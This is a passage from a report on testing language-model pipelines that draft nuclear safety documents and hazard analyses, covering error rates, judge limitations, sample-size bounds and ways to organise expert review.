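Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the chapter and found several kinds of error:

- **Features of other reactors.** The draft described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which the generic reactor's safety case doesn't rely on.
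- **Wrong scale.** It gave a power of 600 megawatts, thirty times the facility's limit.
- **Missing facts.** It contained few numerical parameters and didn't clearly set out safety classifications or system boundaries.
- **Leftover text.** Prompt instructions and parts of the agents' conversations appeared in the chapter.

Some of these faults came from the set-up. The embedding model couldn't process images or tables, the feature for checking the whole document wasn't working, and the project team wrote the prompts without the safety analysts' input. Some design values also didn't exist because the reactor was hypothetical.

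Even so, the reviewers considered the chapter a useful start and estimated that it could save about 50% of the time needed to write the analysis by hand. The estimate appears later in the report as a "demonstrated ~50 percent reduction in document development effort", which overstates the evidence, because nobody timed analysts working with and without the draft. The estimate is still informative because the reviewers know how long such chapters take. But it rests on one overview chapter, and the chapters on hazards and accidents may take longer to check.

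The team also had newer models write one section of the chapter, on the facility's major structures, using the same prompt format, and scored each version from 1 to 5 on four measures.

| Measure | Microsoft tool with GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Citations | 3 | 2 | 5 |

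The GPT-4o version gave the containment's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres a second instead of the correct 5,500. This error is dangerous because it would allow almost twice the leakage. Both newer models gave the right value.

GPT-5.2 received full marks for factual correctness even though it left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong.

The draft's contents also varied with the search settings. A low relevance threshold added plausible features, such as decontamination facilities, that the source documents didn't clearly support, while the strictest threshold left out the wind and snow loads. The team tried most settings only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but a site should still test its settings for both omissions and unsupported additions.

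Sinha Roy and colleagues plan to use the tool next on documents for another Idaho test facility. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) has proposed a method for drafting safety reports on transporting small reactors. The work so far is a preliminary feasibility assessment.

### When the evidence has authority over the model

The licensing system by Mandelli and colleagues, also at Idaho, is designed to prevent a model from filling gaps with general knowledge. The system keeps a record of each passage's document, page and section throughout the process. Before the model writes, software compares the retrieved passages with the topics required by the regulator's guidance and flags any topic without evidence. The model must cite a passage for every factual claim and insert a visible marker where it has no evidence.

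After the model has written a section, software compares each sentence with the evidence and flags any sentence whose cosine similarity to every passage is below 0.30. A second model can then judge the flagged sentences. Finally, the software checks for values that differ between sections.

The team tried the system on about 140 documents for a small research reactor at Idaho State University. The safety report has 53 sections, and the model drafted 47 of them in about 90 minutes. Its drafts contained 201 gap markers across 28 sections. The team used these markers to identify which documents to look for, whereas a human author might have worded the text to avoid the gaps. The software also found three conflicts. In one, the rated power differed between two chapters because one source predated an amendment.

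The first drafts also had critical factual errors. The results table lists four, while the text describes problems in two sections. One section described the reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium, although it is low-enriched. The other left out the fuel's unusual composition, uranium oxide in polyethylene. In both cases, the search had returned general guidance written for other types of reactor.

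The fuel error shows a limit of treating the evidence as authoritative. The false statement came from a real document about the wrong reactor, so the model could cite it correctly. The similarity check would probably have passed the statement because it closely resembled its source. For the nitrogen system, the equivalent would be correctly citing the manual for a vaporiser that the plant doesn't own.

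The team fixed all the known failures by changing the instructions and redrafting nine sections, without changing the code. That is encouraging, but someone had to notice the failures first. The system also made six unsupported claims about equipment that the reactor doesn't have, such as emergency core cooling, because nobody had yet marked that equipment as not applicable.

Gap markers can reveal an omission, which citations cannot, but only if the missing topic is on the list of requirements. If the list includes "effects of low temperature on piping" and the section doesn't analyse them, a marker shows the gap. If the topic isn't on the list, the section can look complete without that analysis.

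### Questions about documents that a regulator has approved

Other studies test whether a model can answer questions from nuclear documents. For *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues wrote 200 questions about two chapters of the safety report for NuScale's small reactor. Their agent, which runs on GPT-4.1, starts from the table of contents. In each of up to four rounds, it opens sections or searches for keywords, then decides whether it has enough evidence.

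The agent answered 81.5% of the questions correctly, according to a majority vote of three language models. A version that chose each step without considering all the evidence it had collected scored 43.5%. This is good evidence that a pipeline should let the model plan its reading. The best conventional search method scored 75.5%, close enough to the agent's score that chance could explain the difference.

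| Type of question | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a fact | 70 | 72.9% |
| Compare facts | 65 | 80.0% |
| Judge whether the design meets a requirement | 65 | 92.3% |

The agent scored highest on the judgment questions, which are closest to a safety reviewer's work, but the right answer to 98% of them is "Yes" because the report describes a design that complies with the rules. The agent got 60 of the 65 right, whereas a program that always answered "Yes" would get about 64. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that these questions do little to distinguish good systems from bad ones. The questions also can't show whether the agent would recognise a defective design.

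The agent can also label links between passages, for example to record that a design violates a requirement. It used the violation label for only three of 7,391 links, but there were no known defects for it to find. All three links were useful notes for a reviewer because they concerned requirements that didn't apply or that the design met only in part.

Jeon and colleagues examined 38 wrong answers and attributed 29 of them mainly to wording that differed from the reference answer. In one, the agent gave the correct volume of a vessel but added a second figure, and the judges marked it wrong. Excluding these 29 answers lowers the failure rate from 19% to 4.5%. The lower figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers sorted the errors by automatic scores for how well the evidence supported each answer. An agent that found the right passages but drew the wrong conclusion could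 therefore be counted among the wording differences. The real failure rate on these questions lies between the two figures.

*RADIANT-LLM* (Ndum, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assistant on design guidance for storing used nuclear fuel. The assistant searches text and figures in a collection that the site controls, and it must cite its sources. Its scores for relevant evidence and for recovering information from figures stayed between 85% and 98% as the collection grew. Commercial chatbots without this search layer invented more facts and made more citation errors. A HAZOP team could use such an assistant to find the header's minimum design temperature, but someone would first have to recognise the need to ask for it.

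### What a missed hazard would do to each score

Suppose that each system had overlooked the brittle header, or a hazard like it. Few of the published measures would have changed much.

| Measure | What it counts | Would a missed hazard lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| F1 in Lee and colleagues | Similarity to the experts' worksheet | Perhaps slightly |
| Valid share in the same study | Valid scenarios among those the model wrote | No |
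| Rows per minute in Liang and Sin | Speed | No |
| Time saved in Sinha Roy and colleagues | Reviewers' estimate of drafting effort | Only if the reviewers noticed |
| Gap markers in Mandelli and colleagues | Required topics without evidence | It would add a marker only if the topic was on the list |
| Accuracy in Jeon and colleagues | Answers about an approved design | No |

Drafting and look-up are still valuable, because an analyst who spends less time formatting chapters and searching for pipe specifications has more time to look for hazards. Whether the analyst uses the time that way depends on the site's management and the review process.

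A site could test whether a model finds hazards by giving it the drawings from a completed HAZOP, without the worksheet, and having it analyse the process. Experts would then count how many of the original scenarios the model found, with separate counts for those that could kill someone and those that cross from one section of the process to another. They would also judge whether any new scenarios are credible, since the original team may have missed some. The test needs a worksheet that isn't on the public internet, because the model might have seen a public one during training.

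A second test would show whether the model uses the drawing or relies on what is typical of such plants. An engineer could delete the low-temperature trip from a copy of the drawing, or connect the solvent tank to a different line, and run the analysis again. The rows for the header and the tank should change. If the model still lists the deleted trip as a safeguard, it is describing a typical nitrogen system instead of this one.

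## Measuring the error rate

A site can't look up how often its own pipeline will miss a hazard. The published tests used other documents, other kinds of work and mostly older models, so the site has to run its own test. A sound one has seven steps:

1. Decide which errors matter, according to the harm they could cause.
2. Have several experts list the hazards of each test job separately.
3. Keep the test jobs, and everything written about them, out of the pipeline's document collection.
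4. Plant known hazards in some of the work plans.
5. Score each stage and the finished report.
6. Work out how low a miss rate the number of cases can demonstrate.
7. Repeat the test after any change of model, prompt or documents.

### Ranking errors by the harm they could do

The site should define its errors before anyone sees a result, because once people know the results, they are tempted to call an awkward miss "minor". The definitions for the nitrogen job might look like this.

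| Error | Example | Likely result | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fatal hazard | No mention of oxygen deficiency | Deaths | Every case, by name |
| Inadequate control accepted | One air test marked "covered" | Deaths | False "covered" rate |
| Unsupported reassurance | "The upstream valve seals fully" | The crew skips a check | Every case, by name |
| Missed minor hazard | No mention of a hot surface | A small burn | Recall |
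| False alarm | A crane lift that isn't planned | A minute of the reviewer's time | Number per report |

A job counts as a failure if the report contains any of the first three errors. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure. If a pipeline fails on 1% of jobs and the site plans 200 jobs a year, the chance of a year with no failure is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

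A pipeline's failure rate depends on its operational profile, the mix of tasks that users bring to it. Suppose a pipeline fails on 2% of routine jobs and 20% of confined-space entries. A test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 11%. At a site where one job in twenty is a confined-space entry, the actual rate would be 2.9%, but those entries would account for about a third of the failures. The site should therefore weight the overall rate by its own mix of work and report the rates for dangerous jobs separately.

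The method assumes that each task starts afresh, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agent workflows in which memory links one task to the next. A pipeline that learns from reviewers' corrections, as REFSafE does, has to return to the same saved state before every test job, or later jobs will test a different system from the first.

### Several experts, working separately

One expert's list of hazards is a risky answer key because it may be incomplete. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, a 2006 study of three British projects, compared method statements (similar to work plans) with the hazards they should have identified. The statements identified at most 89.9% of the hazards on a nuclear project and 72.8% on a railway project. At most 6.7% of the statements identified every hazard. If a site used such a document as its answer key, it would wrongly count as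 false alarms any real hazards that the pipeline found but the document omitted.

Two good teams can also produce different lists of hazards. In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) compared the hazard logs of two contractors competing to supply the same military equipment. Both had experienced analysts and spent nearly the same number of hours on the related safety work. At the end of the assessment phase, one log had 40 hazards and the other 41, with 35 in common. In the comparisons, only one contractor had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation.

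The experts should therefore write their lists before they talk to each other or see the pipeline's output. Someone then has to match the entries, which can be hard when the lists differ in detail. One contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications, while the other listed only "human error". That could count as one match, three matches, or one match and two misses.

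Disagreement about how serious a hazard is is harder to settle. The two contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards that appeared in both logs (66%). Two hazards were rated negligible in one log and catastrophic in the other. Caseley and colleagues could explain most of the large gaps by differences in design, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials, so not all of the disagreement was error. In a plant-scale project reported by Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. Teams that ranked accident scenarios by probability could reach completely different results from teams that ranked them by consequence alone.

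Training and written definitions help reviewers agree. For the car-industry cases in SAFARI, Wu and colleagues trained all the annotators on the definitions and on difficult examples, and a senior engineer settled any remaining disputes between the two reviewers. A site could do the same but should keep a record of the disputes. A hazard that all three experts named belongs in the core of the answer key. A hazard that only one expert named may be a mistake or a real hazard that the other two missed, so the group should discuss it and score it separately.

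### Why old paperwork and models make poor answer keys

Grading against work plans that the site has already approved would be cheaper. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked a similar shortcut in medicine in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Medical researchers often grade computer-written notes against notes that clinicians wrote for the same consultation. All 98 of the clinicians' notes differed materially from the consultation transcripts, averaging about 11 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7 in the other. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy. Approved work plans probably have gaps too, though nobody has counted them in this way.

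A language model shouldn't write the answer key alone either. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models are much better at deciding whether an item belongs in a set than at listing the whole set, where they mostly erred by leaving items out. Reviewing models also caught planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions, because catching an omission requires coming up with an item that isn't on the list.

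Letting the models reason first closed the gap when a simple rule, such as "words with a double letter", defined the set, but no such rule defines the hazards of a job. A model can still suggest additions once the experts have finished their own lists, but if the pipeline runs on the same model, the suggestions will favour hazards the pipeline already finds.

### Hiding the answers and planting hazards

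One accident may appear in several of HARNESS's collections, as an incident report, an injury record and a lessons-learned note. If a test job comes from an accident, the site has to remove all of these records before the test, or the search will retrieve the answer. But the site can't remove anything from the model's training data. Any large model may have been trained on the public 2003 report of the coating-tank deaths, for example, so recent internal jobs make better tests than famous accidents.

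Jobs that later went wrong make especially good test cases because the result doesn't depend on which hazards the experts can imagine. The site can give the pipeline the original work plan and only the documents that existed the day before the accident, then check whether its report includes the hazard that caused the accident. Caseley and colleagues cite experiments by Suokas, who compared hazard studies with accident reports in the same way and found that HAZOP had identified 71% of the hazards. This kind of test covers only hazards that have already hurt someone or nearly done so.

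Deliberately adding hazards to plans fills part of the gap. An engineer could add a second nitrogen line to the drawing of the pit, or change "vent outdoors" to "vent locally" in one step of the plan. Evaluators also need to run the pipeline on the original plan, because a pipeline that warns about nitrogen in every plan would find every added nitrogen hazard.

Planting an omission in a test document takes care. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to delete a single fact completely from a medical note, and 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Work plans also state the same fact in more than one place. If someone deletes "continuous monitoring" from step 3 but leaves an oxygen monitor on the equipment list, the pipeline may reasonably infer that the crew will use it.

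### Scoring each stage and the whole

Suppose that search, extraction and control checking each keep 90% of the real hazards that reach them. The share that survives all three is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

so the pipeline loses more than a quarter of the hazards although every stage looks respectable. To keep 95% overall, each stage would need a recall of 98.3%.

Multiplying the shares of hazards that each stage keeps gives the exact share left at the end of the pipeline if the site measures each stage on the hazards that reach it. If the site tests each stage on perfect input instead, the product is right only if the stages err independently. For example, if three stages each keep 90% of the hazards in such tests, the product is about 73%. The true share is 90% if all three would lose the same hazards, and 70% if each would lose a different tenth.

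A second route can recover only hazards that were lost after the routes split. In HARNESS, incident extraction and failure-mode analysis both depend on the summary. Suppose the summary keeps 90% of the hazards and each route then has two more stages that each keep 90% of what they receive. A single route then finds 73% of the hazards. Each route misses 19% of the hazards in the summary, so two independent routes together find 0.9 × (1 − 0.19²), or about 87%. Adding more routes can't raise this above 90%, because the summary omits the other 10%.

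A pipeline can also fail as a whole even when its individual stages score well. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted sixteen contradictions in four long documents, each between two distant sections that were each correct on their own. Control versions had no contradictions. In a follow-up on two of the documents, a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 found 87.5% of the contradictions. When five agents each reviewed some of the sections and the system merged their reviews, the figure fell to 15%.

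Each of the five might have scored well on its own sections, just as two agents could each approve their part of the nitrogen plan without noticing that the bled gas goes into the pit. Fukui's arrangement was extreme because no agent saw the whole document, whereas most work plans are short enough for one agent to read in full. Only a test of the finished report would show whether a particular pipeline has this problem, and the stage scores would then show where to fix it.

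### The grades GPT-4 gave HARNESS

Das and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate the finished HARNESS reports. It compared 20 randomly chosen reports with their work plans and graded each report from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on five criteria.

| Criterion | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: factual grounding | 5.0 |
| Clarity: use of technical terms | 4.0 |
| Usefulness: support for decisions | 4.0 |
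| Completeness: coverage of hazards, lessons and measures | 3.0 |
| Specificity: relevance to the work plan | 3.0 |

The 5.0 can't support Das and colleagues' conclusion that basing reports on retrieved documents effectively prevents unsupported claims. The paper describes GPT-4 comparing each report with its work plan and doesn't mention giving it any incident documents. If a report said that five people had died in the coating tank instead of three, GPT-4 would have had no incident document to check the number against.

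All five averages are also whole numbers, although an average over 20 reports can fall on any multiple of 0.05. Either the averages were rounded or GPT-4 gave nearly every report the same grades. If GPT-4 did that, its grades couldn't be used to tell a good report from a dangerous one.

Completeness matters most here, and a 3 is hardly reassuring. Das and colleagues take it to mean that the reports captured the major hazards but missed some subtle or site-specific ones. They may be right, but a judge can't establish this without a list of the real hazards. To notice that a report omits oxygen deficiency, GPT-4 would have to redo the hazard analysis and work out from the plan that nitrogen can collect in the pit. GPT-4 also comes from the same developer as GPT-4o, which wrote the reports. If a second nitrogen line ran through the pit but appeared in neither the plan nor the report, no judge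 could find it by comparing the two.

Das and colleagues still plan to measure agreement with experts. Until they do, the grades are evidence that the reports read well, but HARNESS's miss rate is unknown.

### Giving a judge something to check

Stronger judges have the same difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues gave model judges the transcript of a medical consultation and one note at a time, either correct or with a single planted error. They then compared each flawed note's score with that of its correct version, counting a tie as half. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt, voting and automatic prompt improvement didn't make the judges usable on single notes.

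Turning the open question into a series of closed ones did help. The model first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one is in the note. The better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct notes.

A hazard pipeline could use this method to check whether its report has left out anything from the work plan or the retrieved incidents. The method can't identify a missing hazard that appears in neither source. To find those, the judge needs the experts' list. Its task is then much easier, because it only has to check for specific hazards, such as whether the report mentions that the air in the pit could run out of oxygen.

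Wu and colleagues tested a judge of this kind. It received the driving scenario, the experts' answer and the model's answer, and graded how well the two answers agreed. On 180 outputs, the rank correlation between its grades and certified engineers' grades ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 across four measures, where 1 means identical rankings. To check whether the judge, a Qwen model, graded other Qwen models too generously, they had GPT-5.5 grade the same answers. Its correlations with the engineers' grades differed from the Qwen judge's by at most 0.027.

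A site could have experts list the hazards for 20 of its own work plans, then use a model to judge whether each listed hazard is present in or missing from the pipeline's report. A person would check every "missing" verdict and a sample of the "present" ones. This would take the experts a few days and would measure recall, the share of listed hazards that the reports include, instead of giving a grade.

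### A tool that validates itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026, proposes a different kind of check, using a tool that derives rules from the hazards STPA finds in AI safety tools. Twenty-one rules cover writing an analysis, such as not inventing standards, and eight cover the surrounding software, such as logging every model call and recording the model's version.

Ordinary software enforces much of this. For every action each controller can take, the software creates four slots, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Eight automatic checks follow, and the tool won't export a PDF with unresolved errors unless an engineer writes down a reason.

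The slots are useful because they stop the model from skipping a combination unnoticed. But the model also writes the list of controllers. If it leaves out the low-temperature trip on the nitrogen header, the software creates no slots for that trip, and the finished table still looks complete.

The paper offers three main pieces of evidence that the approach works:

- **Recovering the rules.** When the tool analysed its own design, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced text matching 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight machinery rules. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini matched 12 and three.
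- **Resisting bad requests.** On 20 requests meant to provoke faults such as invented citations, the writing rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2.
- **A second tool.** The two Claude models also matched all eight machinery rules when they analysed a code-review assistant.

The second result shows a real improvement in conduct, although the researchers wrote the scoring scheme themselves. The first and third results are weaker than they look because the prompt already contained the rules. Analyses of braking, infusion-pump and aircraft-landing systems under the same full set of rules matched none of the eight, so the models weren't merely repeating the prompt. But the matching relied on keywords, and a rule about logging model calls has little to do with whether an analysis of a nitrogen system is complete.

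The paper is candid about its limits. An earlier result, in which stronger rules seemed to bring much better coverage, disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under controlled settings. Their keyword scanner and a GPT-4o judge agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

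If two graders agree on 80% of items and luck alone would give 60%, kappa is 0.5.

The most important limitation is that no safety engineer independently scored the analyses. The paper describes the tool as an aid to expert review. The tool's checks can confirm that an analysis is tidy, traceable and consistent with the tool's rules, but if the model fails to identify nitrogen as a hazard, it would leave nitrogen out and the analysis would still pass the self-check.

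### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a pipeline goes through 60 critical cases, each with a hazard that could kill, and misses none. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* cases with no miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 60 cases, this gives 4.9%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*, or 5%.

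| Cases with no miss | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 cases with no misses. With one miss in 60 cases, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to nearly 8%, and a site that expects one miss needs 473 cases to show a rate below 1%. Even if experts had checked the 20 HARNESS reports and found no misses, the true miss rate could still have been almost 14%.

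Each case also has to be a separate job. Ten runs of the same job aren't ten independent cases, and neither are ten hazards from one work plan, because a single bad summary could omit them all.

Repeated attempts can also invalidate the calculation. A pipeline with a 5% miss rate has about a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 cases. If a team tries ten versions of a prompt, each with that miss rate and with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%. The team should use one set of cases to improve the prompt and keep another set for a single final test. If the final version fails, the team needs new cases to test its replacement.

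Few sites have 299 suitable jobs with expert answers. Laboratories that do similar work could pool theirs. A site with only 60 jobs can still use the result, but it should report an error rate of "below about 5%" and plan its human review for that rate.

### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

All these measures count misses against a list, and the list may be incomplete. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, can roughly estimate how many items are missing. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

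Caseley and colleagues applied the method to hazards. If one analysis finds *n₁* hazards, another finds *n₂* and *m* are in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*.

Suppose the pipeline finds 20 hazards and an expert team finds 18, with 15 in common. The team found 15 of the pipeline's 20, or 75%. If the team also found 75% of all hazards, there are 18 / 0.75 = 24 in total. Together, the pipeline and the team found 20 + 18 − 15 = 23, so they seem to have missed about one.

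That estimate is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, but any competent analyst would list welding sparks and falls. Suppose that 14 of the 15 shared hazards are this obvious, so they don't show how well the pipeline or the team finds obscure ones. Without them, the pipeline found six hazards and the team four, with one in common. The formula now gives 6 × 4 / 1 = 24 obscure hazards, or 38 in all, so 15 would be missing instead of one.

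The second estimate is also sensitive to how many of the shared hazards were obvious. If only 13 were, the total would be about 31. No version of the method can count a hazard that neither side had any chance of finding.

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists the assumptions behind a two-list estimate. Besides equal chances of being found, they are that the population doesn't change, that nobody loses or misreads the marks, and that the two lists are independent. Each can fail in hazard analysis:

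- **A changing job.** If the planner revises the plan between the two analyses, they cover different hazards.
- **Bad matching.** If nobody notices that "bad air" and "oxygen deficiency" are the same hazard, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Two lost matches in the example would raise it from 24 to almost 28.
- **Shared sources.** If the team and the pipeline read the same incident reports, they will tend to find and miss the same things, which makes the estimate too low.

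Checking whether two lists are dependent requires at least a third list, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of the method's use in public health. Even with three or more lists, the estimated total depends on an assumption that the data can't test, according to *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026).

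An estimate can change considerably during an assessment, as it did for the military equipment. Halfway through, the logs held 45 and 33 hazards with 22 in common, excluding some optional features that the customer later dropped, which gave an estimated total of 67.5. By the end, the estimate was 46.9, mainly because the overlap had grown to 35. The analyses had probably improved, but a different auditor also did the second matching, without seeing the first, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the auditor's judgment.

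The method is therefore better at showing that hazards have been missed than at showing that none have. If someone has checked the matching and the estimate is far above the number of hazards found, the team should keep looking. An estimate close to that number may only mean that both sides found the hazards that were easy to find.

### Different runs, different models

A language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 unsafe actions in each of three runs on one system, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 253 and varied by about 17. Runs with equal counts can still list different items, so a site should track individual hazards. If oxygen deficiency appears in seven of ten runs, a planner who runs the pipeline once has a 30% chance of missing it. Combining several runs would reduce that chance but produce more false alarms.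 The test should use the same number of runs as the planners will.

Differences between models are larger. Under the same settings and for the same system, GPT-4o listed 48 unsafe actions and Claude Sonnet 4 listed about 250. Nobody checked how many were valid, so the longer list isn't necessarily better. But because the gap is so large, figures measured on GPT-4o, such as those in the HARNESS paper, can't serve as estimates for a pipeline running on a leading model of late 2026. The same applies to HAZDIAL's comparisons on GPT-4.1. The newer pipeline will probably miss fewer hazards, but how many fewer is unknown.

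Weaknesses that come from missing information should carry over to future models better than the error rates. A future model may infer more from a work plan than today's models can, but it still won't be able to read a section it isn't given. Fukui tested ten models from six developers. Every model that could find the contradictions alone lost at least two thirds of that ability when the system divided the document, and neither larger models nor extended reasoning prevented the loss. Fox and colleagues found that judges from a second model family also missed omissions, although one of those judges did somewhat better on single notes.

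A new model can also miss hazards that the old one found, even if its average performance improves. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) recommends testing every version of a prompt on reference cases and known traps. One of his traps leaves out a procedure that the analysis needs, so the correct output is a request for the missing document. He also recommends recording the reason for each change and the versions of the model, instructions and source documents. For a hazard pipeline, the most useful comparison of two versions is a list of the hazards that only one found.

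*Who Analyses the Analyser?* warns that the companies hosting models can alter them or route requests differently without changing the model's name. A site can check for unannounced changes by rerunning a small fixed set of critical cases every week. A set of 30 cases would almost certainly produce at least one miss if a change raised the miss rate to 20%, but all 30 would still pass about one time in five if the rate rose to only 5%.

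## Organising review by safety professionals

Even a pipeline that passes its tests will miss some hazards, and sites rely on safety professionals to find them. The professional usually corrects the finished report. This is the cheapest way to organise a review, but starting from the model's list may make it harder to think of hazards that aren't on it.

### Four ways to divide the work

In *The Competence Shadow* (March 2026), the independent researcher Umair Siddique compares four arrangements.

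| Arrangement | Who does what | On the nitrogen job |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-then-check | The model writes the analysis and a person corrects it | The professional reads the model's hazard list and looks for mistakes |
| Separate-then-merge | People and the model write separate lists, and a lead analyst combines them | Nobody sees another list until all are finished |
| Clerical-only | People do the analysis, and the model formats tables and looks up rules | The professional names oxygen deficiency and the model finds the confined-space rule |
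| Person-first | A person writes a list and the model looks for gaps in it | The model reads the professional's list and asks where the bled gas goes |

Siddique argues that the same tool can improve or degrade an analysis depending entirely on how people use it, not on how capable it is.

The usual choice is draft-then-check, in which a model proposes hazards and safety professionals review them. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a careful version of this. Engineers still start from the model's list, however, and mainly remove duplicates, flag irrelevant items and refine the list. Fraunhofer IKS gives no measured results.

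### How a draft can narrow a review

Suppose the model's draft for the nitrogen pit lists five hazards and omits oxygen deficiency. Siddique gives four reasons a competent professional might not add it.

The first is anchoring, where an initial answer biases later judgments towards itself. If the draft treats the job as welding, the professional will easily think of another welding hazard, such as a spark landing on a hose, but will need more effort to start the analysis again from the gas in the pipe.

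Reviewers also tend to spend more effort checking the listed entries than searching for missing ones. Checking five entries takes a predictable amount of time, but a search for a sixth has no clear end and may find nothing. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of reviewers' effort.

A professional who does think of nitrogen may then doubt the idea. The pipeline has searched tens of thousands of incident reports, so its failure to list nitrogen can look like evidence that the hazard isn't real. When the professional's findings match the model's, the match seems to confirm both.

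Finally, managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule. In Siddique's example, they cut an analysis from 40 hours to 24. The finished report doesn't show what analysts would have found in the other 16 hours, so nothing discourages managers from cutting again.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output, or stop searching because of it, when their own judgment would have been better.

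### Putting numbers on the four arrangements

Siddique turns this account into formulas for recall. In the worked example, a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the model finds 65%. For draft-then-check, Siddique assumes that:

- anchoring leaves 80% of the possible hazards within the reviewer's view;
- 30% of the reviewer's effort goes into searching;
- the reviewer keeps 70% of the hazards that the model didn't list;
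- the schedule allows 60% of the normal time.

The reviewer's chance of adding a hazard that the draft missed is then

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.086.

The draft contains 65% of the hazards, and the reviewer adds 8.6% of the remaining 35%:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68.

Together, the person and the model find 17 percentage points fewer hazards than the person would have found alone.

In the person-first arrangement, the model can add only hazards that the person missed. Siddique assumes that reading the person's list costs the model 30% of its ability to find them, and that the person accepts 70% of its correct suggestions:

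0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90.

Clerical-only scores 0.84, slightly below the person alone, because a clerical task may include a safety judgment that nobody noticed. For example, a model told to complete a template might fill in the column for existing safeguards. Siddique assumes that such mistakes have a 3% chance of occurring and that each affects half the hazards.

Separate-then-merge scores 0.88 with three people and one model. The formula is

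1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 0.88.

The 0.12 represents blind spots that everyone shares, and the last term covers hazards that all four miss independently.

Siddique chose all these values as plausible illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The formulas also leave out false alarms and assume that reviewers never delete a real hazard from the draft.

### Checking the calculation

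Siddique gives 0.74 as the recall that a model needs before draft-then-check matches a person working alone. But the paper's own formula gives 0.84:

0.85 × (1 − 0.1008) / (1 − 0.1008 × 0.85) = 0.836,

where 0.1008 is the product of the four assumed reductions. With a model recall of 0.74, the arrangement would find only 76% of the hazards. A site that relied on the printed figure could therefore adopt draft-then-check too early.

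The score of 0.88 for separate-then-merge is hardly evidence for using a model, because three people would score 0.878 without one and 0.879 with one. Most of the benefit comes from having three people analyse the same job.

The same formula gives 0.843 for one person and the model, which is lower than the 0.85 for the person alone. That is impossible if the merged list keeps everything the person found. The formula subtracts shared blind spots from a score that already accounts for the person's misses, so its results can't be compared with the 0.85.

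The gap between draft-then-check and person-first review also depends on the time allowed. Siddique's 0.68 for draft-then-check reflects 60% of the normal time, while the 0.90 for person-first reflects the full time. With full time for both, draft-then-check scores 0.70 and person-first 0.90. With the shorter time for both, the scores are 0.68 and 0.67, so person-first review loses its advantage.

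That last comparison probably understates how well the person-first arrangement performs, because it assumes that analysts with 60% of the time find 60% as many hazards, when they usually find the obvious ones early. If analysts instead find the same share of the remaining hazards in each hour, including hours spent searching a draft, draft-then-check scores 0.71 on the shorter schedule and person-first scores 0.78. Having the person go first still helps when the model is weak, but the gain is much smaller than in the headline figures.

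### When the model is better than the person

The ranking changes if the model finds 95% of the hazards instead of 65%.

| Arrangement | Model finds 65% | Model finds 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-then-check | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Separate-then-merge, three people | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Clerical-only | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Person-first | 0.90 | 0.92 |

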